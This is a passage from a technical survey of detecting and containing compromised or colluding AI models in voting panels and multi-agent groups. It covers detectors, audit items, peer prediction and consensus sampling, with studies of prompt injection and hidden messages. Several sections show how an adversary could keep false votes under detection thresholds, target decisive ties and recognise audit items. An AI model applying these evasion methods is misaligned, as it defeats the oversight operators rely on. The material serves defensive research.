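The defences so far protect the group's answer without needing to identify the bad member. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a detector to find that member. They represent the group as a graph, with a point for each member and a link for each channel between members. A language model converts the members' messages into lists of numbers called embeddings. A graph neural network then combines each member's own messages with those it received and estimates the probability that the member is under attack. After each round, the system blocks outgoing messages from every flagged member.

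The network learns from conversations in which the researchers know which members were attacked. They assigned some members to spread misinformation, gave others false memories and exposed others to malicious instructions in a tool's output. They measured how often the attacks succeeded at the start and after three rounds of discussion. The following results are for members connected in a chain.

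| Model and attack | Success at the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, misinformation on commonsense questions | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, malicious tool output | 3.1% | 36.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, misinformation on school mathematics | 14.2% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, malicious tool output | 50.0% | 69.6% | 60.8% |

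In the two GPT-4o-mini cases, G-Safeguard kept the attack from spreading but did little to reduce its initial success. With GPT-4o on mathematics, discussion without any defence reduced the attack's success, so G-Safeguard could improve the result by less than a point. With Llama, the attack still spread despite G-Safeguard, though more slowly.

These figures don't measure how often the detector blocked an honest member. Attack success can fall even if the system also silences several harmless members. A correct flag doesn't necessarily identify the attacker either, because the system also aims to flag members that have picked up the misinformation and begun repeating it. An operator would want to silence such a member temporarily but would be wrong to treat it as hostile.

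### Detection at a fixed false-flag rate

Xu and Ounis measured detection directly, with each detector set to flag 5% of honest proposals. The planted members voted with the honest majority, so they would pass every check on the vote matrix. They cited real evidence but gave corrupted reasons. Some overstated the scope of a conclusion, for example by turning a finding about one decade into a claim about a century. Others replaced the reasoning with an argument that the evidence did not support. Half of the attacks also imitated the honest members' vocabulary, sentence structure, length and confidence.

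The most successful detector was also one of the simplest. It lists the words that more than half of the other members used, then calculates

suspicion = 1 − (shared words / all distinct words in either list).

Suppose a member uses 40 distinct words, the common list has 30, and 24 words appear in both. Together the two lists contain 46 distinct words, so the score is 1 − 24/46 = 0.48. The table shows the percentage of attacks that this detector and three others caught.

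| Detector | Stretched scope | Stretched scope, imitating honest style | Replaced reasoning | Replaced reasoning, imitating honest style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 0% | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Shared words | 38% | 40% | 80% | 68% |
| Shared evidence citations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 30% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The first three rows are based on 50 attacks per column, and the GPT-4o row on only ten. The embeddings came from a model trained to resist Byzantine members, yet they were almost useless here. Embeddings place texts with similar topics and conclusions close together, and these attacks changed neither. G-Safeguard also uses text embeddings, so it might have trouble with this kind of attack too, although its embeddings come from a different model and it combines them with information about who wrote to whom.

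Even if a detector wrongly flags each honest member only 5% of the time, most of its flags will be false when attacks are rare. In a group with eight honest members and two hostile ones, a detector that catches 40% of attacks raises an average of 0.8 correct flags and 0.4 false ones per question, so a third of its flags are false. If hostile members are present on only one question in a hundred, the detector raises about 50 false flags and 0.8 correct ones over those hundred questions.

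It is hard to do better because honest members differ from each other. On ten of the claims, the typical attack was 0.58 to 0.85 radians from the centre of the honest group, measured as an angle between embeddings. A limit loose enough to keep 90% of honest proposals would have to be set at 0.99 radians, which would let most attacks through. Xu and Ounis conclude that no filter can work on free-text explanations, but their own results for shared words suggest that this conclusion is too broad.

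A separate test on eight claims replaced members' explanations with answers of at most six words. This reduced the typical distance for honest answers from 0.43 to 0.02 radians, while attacks stayed at about 0.7. Detection did not clearly improve. The embedding detector caught 50% of attacks, up from 38%, but the shared-word detector caught 50%, down from 81%. With 16 attacks in each condition, these are changes of two and five attacks.

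### What the planted members could react to

Some of the planted members followed a fixed script, while others could respond to the discussion.

| Experiment | Planted members | Behaviour | What they could react to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 6 of 7 | Weaker models trying to answer correctly | Other members' answers |
| Lee and colleagues | 1 to 3 of 7, or 1 of 9 | Replayed answers with false confidence | Nothing |
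| Jo | 1 of 10 workers, up to 7 of 15 evaluators | Scripted answers and scores | Nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | One or more per group | Spread misinformation or malicious instructions | The discussion |
| Xu and Ounis | 2 of 10 | Voted for a wrong answer or corrupted the reasons | Honest proposals, in some tests |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 1 to 4, with 8 honest members | Tried to prevent agreement | The discussion |

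None of the planted models could see a detector's score and revise their messages until it fell. Those that imitated the honest members' style came closest, but they had only a general instruction to blend in. Xu and Ounis expect that a planted model could defeat the shared-word detector by copying the honest members' vocabulary and rearranging the words to change their meaning, but they did not test this.

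## What an adversary that knows the detector can hide

An adaptive adversary controls one or more witnesses and chooses their votes knowing how the detector works. Suppose it controls only G. It knows the formula, the threshold and how often honest witnesses normally disagree, but it can't change the votes of A to F or tell audit items from ordinary ones. Its biggest advantage would be reading the peers' votes before G votes, because it would then know how each vote G could cast would affect G's record and the verdict. If votes are blind, it has to guess those effects.

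Either way, some false votes will go undetected, because honest witnesses also disagree with their peers. A detector that allows some honest disagreement has to allow the same amount from G.

### The square-root limit

In the 400-item example, honest witnesses disagree with the peer majority on 15% of items, or about 60. Each item adds 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 to the variance of that count, so for n independent items the standard deviation is √(0.1275n), or about 7 items when n = 400. With a threshold of 2.7 standard deviations, the operator flags a witness only if its disagreements exceed the normal number by more than

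2.7 × √(0.1275n).

This allows 19 extra disagreements in 400 items and about 190 in 40,000. Collecting a hundred times as many items cuts the share of votes that G can falsify from 4.8% to 0.5%, but the number of false votes grows tenfold. If each false vote settles a payout, the adversary earns more from the larger record.

These figures are maximums for an adversary that can keep an exact count of its disagreements. If G votes blind and also makes ordinary mistakes, an average of 19 extra disagreements would trigger a flag about half the time. To keep that risk near 5%, G would have to average seven or eight.

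The square-root limit also assumes that all honest witnesses have the same true agreement rate. If an operator allows for a 3-point spread in those rates to avoid false flags, the adversary can hide many more divergent votes.

| Items | Extra disagreements allowed, luck only | Extra disagreements allowed, 3-point spread |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19 (4.8%) | 38 (9.4%) |
| 4,000 | 61 (1.5%) | 330 (8.2%) |
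| 40,000 | 193 (0.5%) | 3,250 (8.1%) |

With the spread, the allowance barely shrinks as a share, because more votes from G do not make honest witnesses any more alike.

A capable model can hide even more. Suppose G would match the peer majority on 90% of items if it voted honestly. It could then drop to 85% and still look typical, which allows 20 extra disagreements in 400 items and 2,000 in 40,000. Comparing G with its own past votes would reveal the drop only if G was honest at first, because a witness that was hostile from the start would have no honest record to compare against.

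An adversary with a narrow target is easier to catch. If all 19 extra disagreements fall among 80 items on one subject, G's disagreements on that subject are 5.9 standard deviations above normal, and the threshold for seven witnesses and five subjects is 3.2. But the operator gains this advantage only if its grouping of items matches the adversary's target.

### Votes that decide the verdict

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, but a false vote does harm only when it changes the verdict. If the six other witnesses are each independently right 85% of the time, they split three to three with probability

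20 × 0.85³ × 0.15³ = 4.1%,

where 20 is the number of ways to choose which three are right. G's vote decides these items. They also have no peer majority, so they don't count towards G's agreement rate. In 40,000 items there would be about 1,660 of them, more than eight times the 193 disagreements that the square-root limit allows.

The same thing happens when an adversary controls several witnesses. In a panel of seven, at least three of the other six witnesses agree with any witness on the winning side, so it never disagrees with the peer majority. If an adversary can read the honest votes and casts false votes only where they will win, those votes don't lower its witnesses' agreement rates. The next table assumes that the remaining witnesses are honest, independent and each right 85% of the time.

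| Witnesses the adversary controls | Items it can decide | Panel accuracy if it makes all of those verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 4% | 95.3% |
| 2 of 7 | 16% | 83.5% |
| 3 of 7 | 48% | 52.2% |

Seven honest witnesses would be right on 98.8% of items. If three of them are hostile, the panel is right on only slightly more than half, and the disagreements count against the honest witnesses.

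Blind votes make this much harder, because a false vote that loses usually goes on the record as a disagreement. They don't remove the problem, because the adversary can partly predict when its peers will tie. In the earlier mix of easy items (each witness right 95% of the time) and hard ones (55%), six independent peers tie on 0.2% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. A false vote on a hard item would go against a peer majority 44% of the time, compared with 34% for an honest vote. That difference would show up in a long record but could easily be missed in a short one.

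Real models' errors are correlated, as Kohli measured, and this can make ties rarer or more common. The two invented panels have the same effective number of votes, but six witnesses from panel 1 would tie on 3.9% of items and six from panel 2 on 13.8%. Instead of modelling the tie rate, an operator can count the items on which G's peers tied. If the budget for checking verdicts against outside evidence is limited, checking the verdicts on those items is also most useful, as in Shu's experiment with computer code.

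A small share of votes can also have a large effect on rankings. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple word counts could identify which model wrote an answer, usually with more than 95% accuracy, and simulated an attacker who votes only when a chosen model appears. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322 false votes, and moving it to first took 3,127, although the model already had 47,703 votes. Because the model appeared only occasionally, the attacker would have needed about 18,000 conversations to cast the 322 votes. The site's developers knew of no real attempt, and the simulation left out their defences against bots.

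### Hostile workers that look like honest ones

Jagabathula and colleagues proved how much damage a much stronger adversary can do. Their "sophisticated" adversaries know every honest worker's votes, coordinate perfectly, have unlimited computing power and aim to change as many verdicts as possible. Each honest worker labels only some of the items, as on a review site, while the adversaries can label any items they like.

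That setting is dangerous because a few adversaries can outvote the honest workers on every item. Suppose 100 honest workers who never make mistakes label 1,000 items, with five honest votes on each item. Six adversaries then vote wrongly on every item. They make up less than 6% of the workers but win each vote six to five. Simple majority voting gets all 1,000 items wrong, and so does EM if it starts from the majority vote.

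The soft penalty fails too. It divides one penalty equally among the workers on each side, so every honest worker gets a penalty of 1/5 and every adversary gets 1/6. An operator who removed the workers with the highest penalties would remove honest ones.

The hard penalty, which one worker on each side takes in full, works better here. The 100 honest workers share 1,000 penalties, or 10 each, while the six adversaries share another 1,000, or about 167 each. For each item, Jagabathula and colleagues' rule compares the two penalized workers and accepts the answer of the one with the lower total, which gets all 1,000 items right.

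They also prove a bound for adversaries who choose their votes more carefully. Let d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on be the penalties that the honest workers would receive without any adversaries, from highest to lowest. If honest workers never err, k adversaries can change at most

d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂ₖ

verdicts, or only the first k terms if at most one adversary ever votes correctly. For the six adversaries above, the bounds are 120 and 60 items out of 1,000. The intuition is that an adversary has to keep its penalty total low to win an item. Every extra item it attacks adds to the total that the adversaries share, so a small group can't attack the whole set without giving itself away.

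The proof assumes that every item gets at least one correct honest vote. It also treats honest workers as either perfect or error-prone, and each error-prone worker adds a term to the bound. All language models make mistakes, so every honest witness would be error-prone and the sum would cover every item. The hard penalty might still help an AI panel, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Another of their theorems sets a minimum on the damage, whatever rule the operator uses. The simplest case has one honest worker and one adversary, who votes the opposite way on every item. The same votes could appear if the right answers were all reversed and the workers' roles exchanged. A rule with no information about which worker is honest has to give the same verdicts in both situations. Each verdict is wrong in one of them, so in at least one situation the rule gets half or more of the items wrong.

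With k adversaries, the same argument applies to any set of items labelled by at most k honest workers in total. The adversaries mirror those workers' votes, and by the theorem, at least half of the largest such set can get wrong verdicts. For some ways of assigning items, the k adversaries are indistinguishable from k honest workers, so a guess about which group is hostile is right only half the time.

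The theorem implies no damage to a panel of four honest and three hostile witnesses who all vote on every item. The hostile witnesses can mirror only three of the honest ones, so every item also has a vote from the fourth. If the honest witnesses never erred, a majority vote would always be right. The danger arises when an operator divides the work. Suppose the operator has sixty honest witnesses for many subjects but always sends legal questions to the same five. Five hostile witnesses with access to those questions could mirror them, and no rule based on votes alone could guarantee getting more than half of the legal questions right. If the operator instead assigns witnesses to questions at random, few questions share the same five. The minimum damage can then fall to about one item, although the actual damage could still be greater.

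### Collusion by almost half of the workers

The number of hostile witnesses that a method can tolerate depends on what it assumes about the honest ones. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half of the workers to collude on yes/no items. The rest must have fixed error rates below 50% and make mistakes independently. Their method starts from the agreement rate of two workers with error rates e₁ and e₂:

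agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂ + 2c.

Here c is the covariance between the two workers' errors. Seven witnesses give 21 agreement rates but 28 unknowns (seven error rates and 21 covariances), so the equations alone have many solutions. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that at most one solution remains if at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers are honest in the sense above, which makes their covariance with every other worker zero. The operator doesn't need to know which workers are honest.

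To see why, suppose two different groups could each be the honest one. If both contain at least half of the workers plus two, they share at least four members. The three-witness formula from earlier gives those members' error rates, and their agreement with everyone else gives the remaining ones, so the two explanations are the same. This can fail when exactly half of the workers are honest. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case with two solutions in which the halves swap roles and every worker has an error rate below 50% in both.

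The condition allows 28 colluders in a crowd of sixty but only one in a panel of seven, where n/2 + 2 is 5.5 and so at least six witnesses must be honest. Convergence may also be slow, because the bound on the error in the estimates shrinks with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates. Halving that bound takes about 256 times as many items. The colluders can plan their answers together, but each vote can depend only on the item, not on how the honest workers have just voted.

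Even a perfect estimate of G's error rate would miss a rare, well-aimed attack. If G votes falsely on one item in 200 and is otherwise accurate, its error rate is low, and the method will correctly estimate it as low. Shared errors between honest language models are a more basic obstacle, because a model that shares errors with any other witness no longer has zero covariance with every other witness.

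*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) covers crowds in which many pairs of workers share no items. For yes/no items, its method starts, like the three-witness formula, from the product of two workers' values of 2p − 1. Dividing that product by one worker's value gives an estimate of the other's. In the three-witness example, witness 1's value is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8 when estimated from witness 2 and 0.16/0.2 = 0.8 when estimated from witness 3. An estimate that relies on a hostile worker could be almost any number, so for each worker the algorithm discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, averages the rest and repeats with the new values.

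Trimming works as long as each worker has few hostile colleagues and the honest workers are well connected through shared items. When the operator assigns work at random, the tolerable share of adversaries falls as the crowd grows, but extremely slowly. Ma and Olshevsky calculate that it would still be about 16% in a crowd of ten billion. (The formula describes very large crowds and says little about a panel of seven.)

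Their method had the lowest error on 16 of 17 real datasets of human labels to which simulated adversaries were added. On several large datasets, it was the only method tested that could cope when about half of the workers were corrupted. Other methods did better on some of the original datasets, without added adversaries. The simulated adversaries coordinated in some tests, but they followed preset strategies and did not react to the algorithm's output.

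### How much accuracy detectors lose when attackers adapt

The clearest measurements of adaptation come from research on malicious human workers. In the 2014 study *Man vs. Machine*, Wang, Wang and colleagues examined 28,947 accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo whose owners had taken paid jobs such as reposting spam. They trained detectors on 35 features of account behaviour, including how often an account posted in bursts and how many people replied to it. The best detector was 95% accurate overall and 99% accurate for accounts that had completed more than 100 jobs.

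Simulated workers then made some features look normal by replacing their values with those of a typical user. The results depended heavily on what the workers knew.

| What guides the workers' changes | Features changed | Workers who escape |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the detector, a separate plan for each worker | 1 | 20–50%, depending on the detector |
| Full knowledge of the detector, a separate plan for each worker | 5 | 99% |
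| Full knowledge of the detector, one plan for everyone | 15 | 99% |
| Knowledge of normal users only | 15 | Up to 98%, against the weakest detector |
| Random choice of features | 15 | Under 40% |

The full-knowledge results are a worst case, because the best plan could only be found by trying combinations of features against the detector itself. A real worker would also lose income by behaving more like an ordinary user. Detectors trained only on the busiest workers were more accurate at first but easier to escape, because they had learned to recognise workers by extreme behaviour, and a small change was enough to look normal.

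These detectors looked at account behaviour rather than votes. A brief literature search found no test in which an adversary adapted to a detector that compares language models' votes, although such a test may exist. *RoPoLL* tested a similar setting, with 13 language-model judges and up to half of the scores corrupted, but it used four fixed types of corruption. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most security tests of AI agents use a fixed attack and leave out the false-flag rate, and that defences typically do worse when attackers can query the system and refine their attack.

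The closest tests on language models used other kinds of detector. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studied agents that pass one another internal numerical states instead of text. One filter rejected states whose magnitude was out of line with those of honest peers. An attacker with full access to the system kept the magnitude normal and optimised everything else to make the right answer less likely. The filter rejected none of 65 malicious states, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 32.3% to 7.7%. On a second dataset, it rejected none of 100. The researchers then trained a detector on more than magnitude. It raised accuracy from 12.3% to 16.9% against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, but when the attacker optimised against this detector too, it rejected none of the 65. Theory would predict this, since the attacker controlled every number that the detector measured.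 An adversary can vary a vote in far fewer ways than an internal state, so attacks on vote-based detectors may not reduce accuracy by the same amount.

A weaker adaptation had less effect in *BlindGuard* (2025), which describes an anomaly detector for groups of agents that exchange text. The attacker gave the hostile agent the correct answer and told it to imitate the reasoning for that answer while defending a false one. The detector still separated hostile agents from honest ones well. But the test covered only one simple strategy, with GPT-4o-mini on commonsense questions, and nothing in the published description suggests that the attacker could revise its messages after seeing the detector's scores.

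Updating a detector after an attack can help it catch attacks it missed, but can also increase false flags. *CAITLYN* (2026) tested a filter that blocks malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input. The attacker could read four of the filter's rules and had up to five attempts, with a pass-or-fail answer after each. It got 38 rewritten attacks through, or 33.6% of those the filter had blocked. One update caught all 38 but raised the share of harmless inputs blocked from 0.4% to 2.0%. The update had those 38 attacks to learn from, so the result doesn't show how it would perform against the attacker's next attempts.

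The best result against attackers who adapt to the detector comes from *AgentShield* (2026), which plants fake tools as traps to reveal when an attacker has taken over an agent, rather than comparing agents with their peers. *AgentShield* tested 48 attacks designed to avoid detection, some of which assumed full knowledge of the defence. Each attack ran three times in each of three languages on four models, for a total of 1,728 runs. No runs escaped detection on the commercial models, and seven did on the open ones. Agents called fake tools 87 times even when the attacker's instructions named one and warned against using it.

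That success may depend on the attacker and the agent being separate. The attacker knew about the traps but could influence the agent only through text, and the agent didn't reliably follow the warning. An adversary that runs its own witness chooses the votes directly, so a trap would work only if the adversary couldn't recognise it.

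## What to do with a flagged witness

When a detector flags G, the operator has to decide whether to keep counting G's votes. That decision depends first on how likely the flag is to be correct.

### The chance that a flag is correct

Suppose 2% of witnesses are compromised, meaning that someone hostile controls them, and the detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 witnesses, it flags 18 of the 20 compromised ones and 49 of the 980 others. Only 18 of the 67 flagged witnesses, or 27%, are compromised.

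| Witnesses that are compromised | Compromised witnesses caught | Other witnesses flagged | Chance that a flagged witness is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 100% | 5% | 29% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% more than doubles the chance that a flagged witness is compromised, while catching every compromised witness would barely raise it. That chance depends just as much on the share of witnesses that are compromised, which the operator usually has to guess.

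If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged G, the 27% would rise to 87%, provided the two detectors' false flags are unrelated. Running the same test on new votes doesn't meet that condition, because an honest but unusually cautious model will stay cautious and the test will flag it again. A different kind of check, such as testing whether G's provider has swapped the model, comes closer to meeting it.

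### Review, lower weight, suspension and removal

The mildest response is to have someone review G's disputed votes, its configuration and the messages it received, while its votes still count. A review takes labour but does no damage if the flag is false, so it suits a flag with a 27% chance of being correct.

Removing G on the strength of that flag would probably make the panel worse. In a panel of seven, G's vote matters only when the other six tie. If G is honest and as accurate as its peers, it is right on 85% of those items. If it is compromised, assume it is wrong on all of them. With a 27% chance of compromise, G's vote on a tied item is right 0.73 × 0.85 = 62% of the time, which is better than the coin toss that would replace it. Removal pays only when the chance of compromise exceeds 41%. (An attacker will probably pick the most valuable items, which lowers that threshold.)

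Lowering G's weight sounds like a sensible compromise. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weight for a witness that is right with probability x on items with K possible answers, assuming independent errors:

weight = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

For yes/no items, a peer that is right 85% of the time gets a weight of 1.73, and G, at 62%, gets 0.50, or 29% of a peer's vote. If the other six have equal weights, G's lower weight doesn't change the result, because its vote still decides every three–three split. Lower weights help only if the peers' weights differ or the operator requires a minimum lead. In tests with four language models, including GPT-4o, Ai and colleagues estimated the weights without an answer key and gained 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points over a simple majority.

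To suspend G, the operator keeps sending it items but stops counting its votes. Evidence about G continues to accumulate, and the operator can reverse the decision. If the other six err independently, they tie on about 4% of items, few enough for a person to settle. The operator shouldn't announce the suspension, since an adversary could vote honestly until it ends.

Permanent removal needs stronger evidence than divergence, because removing every outlier would also remove the dissenters who are right. Evidence from outside the vote matrix is preferable, such as an invented document or repeated failures on audit items.

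### Audit items

Audit items test a witness against known answers instead of its peers' votes. Suppose a compromised G votes wrongly on a random 2% of items, an honest witness never misses an audit item, and G can't tell audit items from ordinary ones. G gets all 100 audit items right with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%, so the audit exposes it with probability 87%. Raising that probability to 95% takes 149 items. If G passes all 100, its chance of being compromised falls from 27% to about 5%.

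G is much harder to catch if honest witnesses also make mistakes. If they miss 15% of audit items and G misses 17%, a single miss is very weak evidence, and the operator has to detect a difference of two percentage points. A test that falsely flags 5% of honest witnesses would need about 2,000 audit items to catch G 80% of the time. Errors in the answer key can also make an honest witness look faulty. If 1% of the operator's answers are wrong, a perfect witness has a 63% chance of being marked wrong on at least one of 100 audit items.

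Audit items need the same mix of subjects, difficulty and money at stake as the ordinary items. G may attack only hard or ambiguous items, where a false vote looks like an honest mistake, and an audit limited to very easy items with indisputable answers would never catch it.

That also makes the audit items harder to recognise. If G recognises 90% of them and answers those honestly, the chance of exposing it with 100 items drops from 87% to 18%. An audit item is easy to recognise if it reuses an earlier question, particularly when several compromised witnesses share information, or if it asks about an event whose outcome is already public.

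One solution is for the operator to lock all the votes, then pick ordinary items at random to audit and research their answers. G cannot recognise the audit items when it votes, because they have not been chosen yet. However, the research takes time and money, and some items have no answer that anyone can establish.

### Trusted ratings when most raters are unreliable

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, use ratings made after the fact in this way. They study human crowdsourcing, and argue that questions with known answers don't suit open-ended tasks like translation, which have many good answers, and may fail when raters collude, as students might when they grade one another.

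In the simplest version of the problem, n raters judge n items whose quality lies between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the operator's on average and their errors are independent. The other raters may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. Each rater judges up to k randomly chosen items, and the operator judges k₀. The aim is to find the best fraction β of the items.

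The theorem states that, with at least 99% probability, the average quality of the selected items is within ε of the best possible selection if

k ≥ C₁ / (βα³ε⁴) and k₀ ≥ C₂ log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²).

The theorem doesn't give values for the constants C₁ and C₂. Neither bound contains n, so the operator's work doesn't grow with the number of items. α doesn't have to exceed one half. Halving α multiplies the ratings needed from each rater by eight, but it adds little to the operator's work because α appears only inside a logarithm in that bound.

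The theorem shows that the task is possible, but the numbers of ratings it calls for are not realistic. With 30% of raters reliable, β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and both constants set to 1, the formulas give 3.7 million ratings from each rater and about 5,800 from the operator. Steinhardt and colleagues expect that the first number could be lower, while the second is close to the minimum.

A few trusted ratings are enough because the operator uses them to choose between groups of raters rather than check every item. Reliable raters rank the items similarly, so they form one large group. If they make up 30% of the crowd, there can be at most three separate groups of that size. The method assumes that raters share a few common patterns and fills in the missing ratings accordingly. It then finds the raters whose estimated favourites best match the operator's own ratings. When fewer than half of the raters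 are reliable, the operator's ratings are necessary, because adversaries could otherwise pass for the reliable group by copying its pattern of ratings onto shuffled items.

The same idea is practical on a small panel. Say an adversary controls four of seven witnesses, and the three honest ones are right on 90% of the yes/no items where the two groups disagree. The operator checks five of those items at random and trusts the group that is right on most of them. This picks the honest group 99% of the time, even though it is the minority.

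The theorem assumes that reliable raters err independently, which may not hold well for language models. If the honest witnesses share a misconception, the operator's checks may still identify the best group, but its members will all be wrong on the same items.

### How penalties change votes

So far, the witnesses have voted the same way regardless of what the operator does with the results. That may change if the operator penalizes divergence. Suppose a witness assigns a 70% probability to "no" being right and an 80% probability to the majority voting yes. If its owner earns $1 whenever it matches the majority, a yes vote earns 80 cents on average and a no vote earns 20, so the rule rewards the witness for voting against its own estimate.

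People respond to this kind of pressure. Jungmin Lee's 2008 study of figure skating found that judges avoid marks that stand out from their colleagues' marks. Marks that agree may therefore reflect the judges' wish to fit in as well as the quality of the skating.

Oracles that reward voters for matching the result create the same incentive with money, as UMA's fines for minority votes do. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes a Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. One holder with more than a quarter of UMA's voting tokens forced a "yes", although there was no evidence of a deal. A fine for disagreeing with such a result falls on the voters who followed the evidence. (Gensyn is promoting its own AI-based alternative to UMA.)

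If witnesses are penalized for disagreeing, a model's owner may lose money, and a developer could train the model to match other models' answers. An operator can also produce conformity unintentionally by repeatedly replacing the witness that agrees least. Blind voting doesn't prevent conformity, because a witness can guess the popular answer without seeing any votes. It is safer to base rewards and penalties on items the operator has checked against outside evidence.

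### Rewarding informative dissent

The operator can also change what they count. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each voter for an answer and a prediction of how the others will vote. They select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

For example, a bet seems to have been won, but one clause in the contract excludes this case. Five of seven witnesses miss the clause, vote yes and predict that 90% of votes will be yes. The other two vote no but still predict 80% yes, because the clause is easy to miss.

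| | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 87% | 71% |
| No | 13% | 29% |

The rule selects "no", despite the five-to-two vote for "yes", because "no" received a larger share of the vote than the witnesses predicted on average. The rule works here because the witnesses who know about the clause can also foresee the others' mistake. If the average prediction had been 65% "yes", the rule would have selected "yes".

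MIT News reported that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote when human crowds answered questions on topics including state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices. But a hostile witness can lie in its prediction as well as its vote. Suppose the right answer is yes, five honest witnesses vote yes, and two hostile ones vote no while predicting that everyone will vote yes. The false predictions raise the expected share of yes votes, so "no" wins if the honest witnesses' average prediction for yes is above 60%, even though it would lose a majority vote.

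The early results on language models are poor. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested the surprisingly popular rule and several variants of a related scoring rule on 871 code-review items judged by four models. It found that all of them were about one point less accurate than a simple majority vote, although the scoring-rule variants produced better-calibrated confidence.

Ai and colleagues explain why the rule can fail. They calculate the predictions from how often models agree, instead of asking the models for them. In their example, two witnesses are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is two to two. Because the reliable pair always agree, the expected vote for their answer is 2.33. Their answer gets only 2 votes, so the rule picks the guessers' answer. An "inverse" version calculates each prediction as if the witness had given the other answer.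 The expected vote for the right answer is then 1.67, so it wins with its 2 votes.

In a simulation with four independent witnesses that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the inverse rule was right on 90.5% of yes/no items, a simple majority on 85.1% and the surprisingly popular rule on 79.9%. On three real datasets, the inverse rule's advantage over the majority was about one percentage point or less. The inverse rule also rewards witnesses for agreeing regularly, which is dangerous if they agree because one person controls them.

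Peer prediction is a broader family of methods that reward an answer for helping to predict other answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a separate model, which they call an expert, estimate the probability of one witness's answer before and after reading another's:

score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading).

G scores 0.29 if its answer raises the expert's probability for A's actual answer from 0.60 to 0.80, -0.29 if it lowers the probability to 0.45, and zero if it is uninformative. A dissenter can score well because a witness that understands a tricky question may help the expert predict where the others will go wrong.

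Qiu and colleagues prove that no witness gains by lying alone if the others are honest and everyone starts from the same beliefs. If the pool is large and varied enough, the result holds approximately even when beliefs differ. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores from an expert with only 135 million parameters. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge that graded the answers directly.

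In that experiment, only one of the four models supplying answers was told to deceive. The proofs don't cover collusion either, and witnesses that coordinate their lies make one another's answers easy to predict. More votes may not help without outside checks. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on five benchmarks and found that polling was not consistently more accurate than a single answer, even at 25 times the cost.

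### Consensus sampling

The responses above are ways to work out which witness to trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead describes an algorithm that combines k models, of which s are assumed to be safe, without identifying the unsafe ones. It is meant for harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a message hidden in an image.

The algorithm picks a model at random and takes one output from it. It then looks up the probability that each of the k models would have produced that output, and accepts it with probability

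average of the s smallest probabilities / average of all k probabilities.

If the algorithm rejects the output, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it abstains. With three models and s set to 2, an output to which the models assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 has a 75% chance of acceptance. An output that a malicious model produces with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.0001 has a chance of about 1 in 3,000. A brilliant answer that only one model would give is just as likely to be rejected. Kalai and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since the model that gives it could also be the malicious one.

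The guarantee is that, for any kind of unsafe output,

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

If the safe models produce a certain harm one time in a million and R is 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000. The guarantee is weak for common failures. In a talk on the method, Kalai (2025) gives the example of models with a 5% chance of being jailbroken, for which a factor of 10 raises the limit to 50%.

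The drawback is that the method sometimes abstains, and how often depends on how much the safe models' outputs overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ, or 35% for R = 10 and 12% for R = 20. However, doubling R also doubles the upper bound on the risk. Outputs overlap much more for short factual answers and yes/no decisions than for long texts, which may hardly overlap at all.

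Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. The algorithm never returned any of those images. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. The hostile source was easy to reject, though, because it assigned a probability of 1 to its own image.

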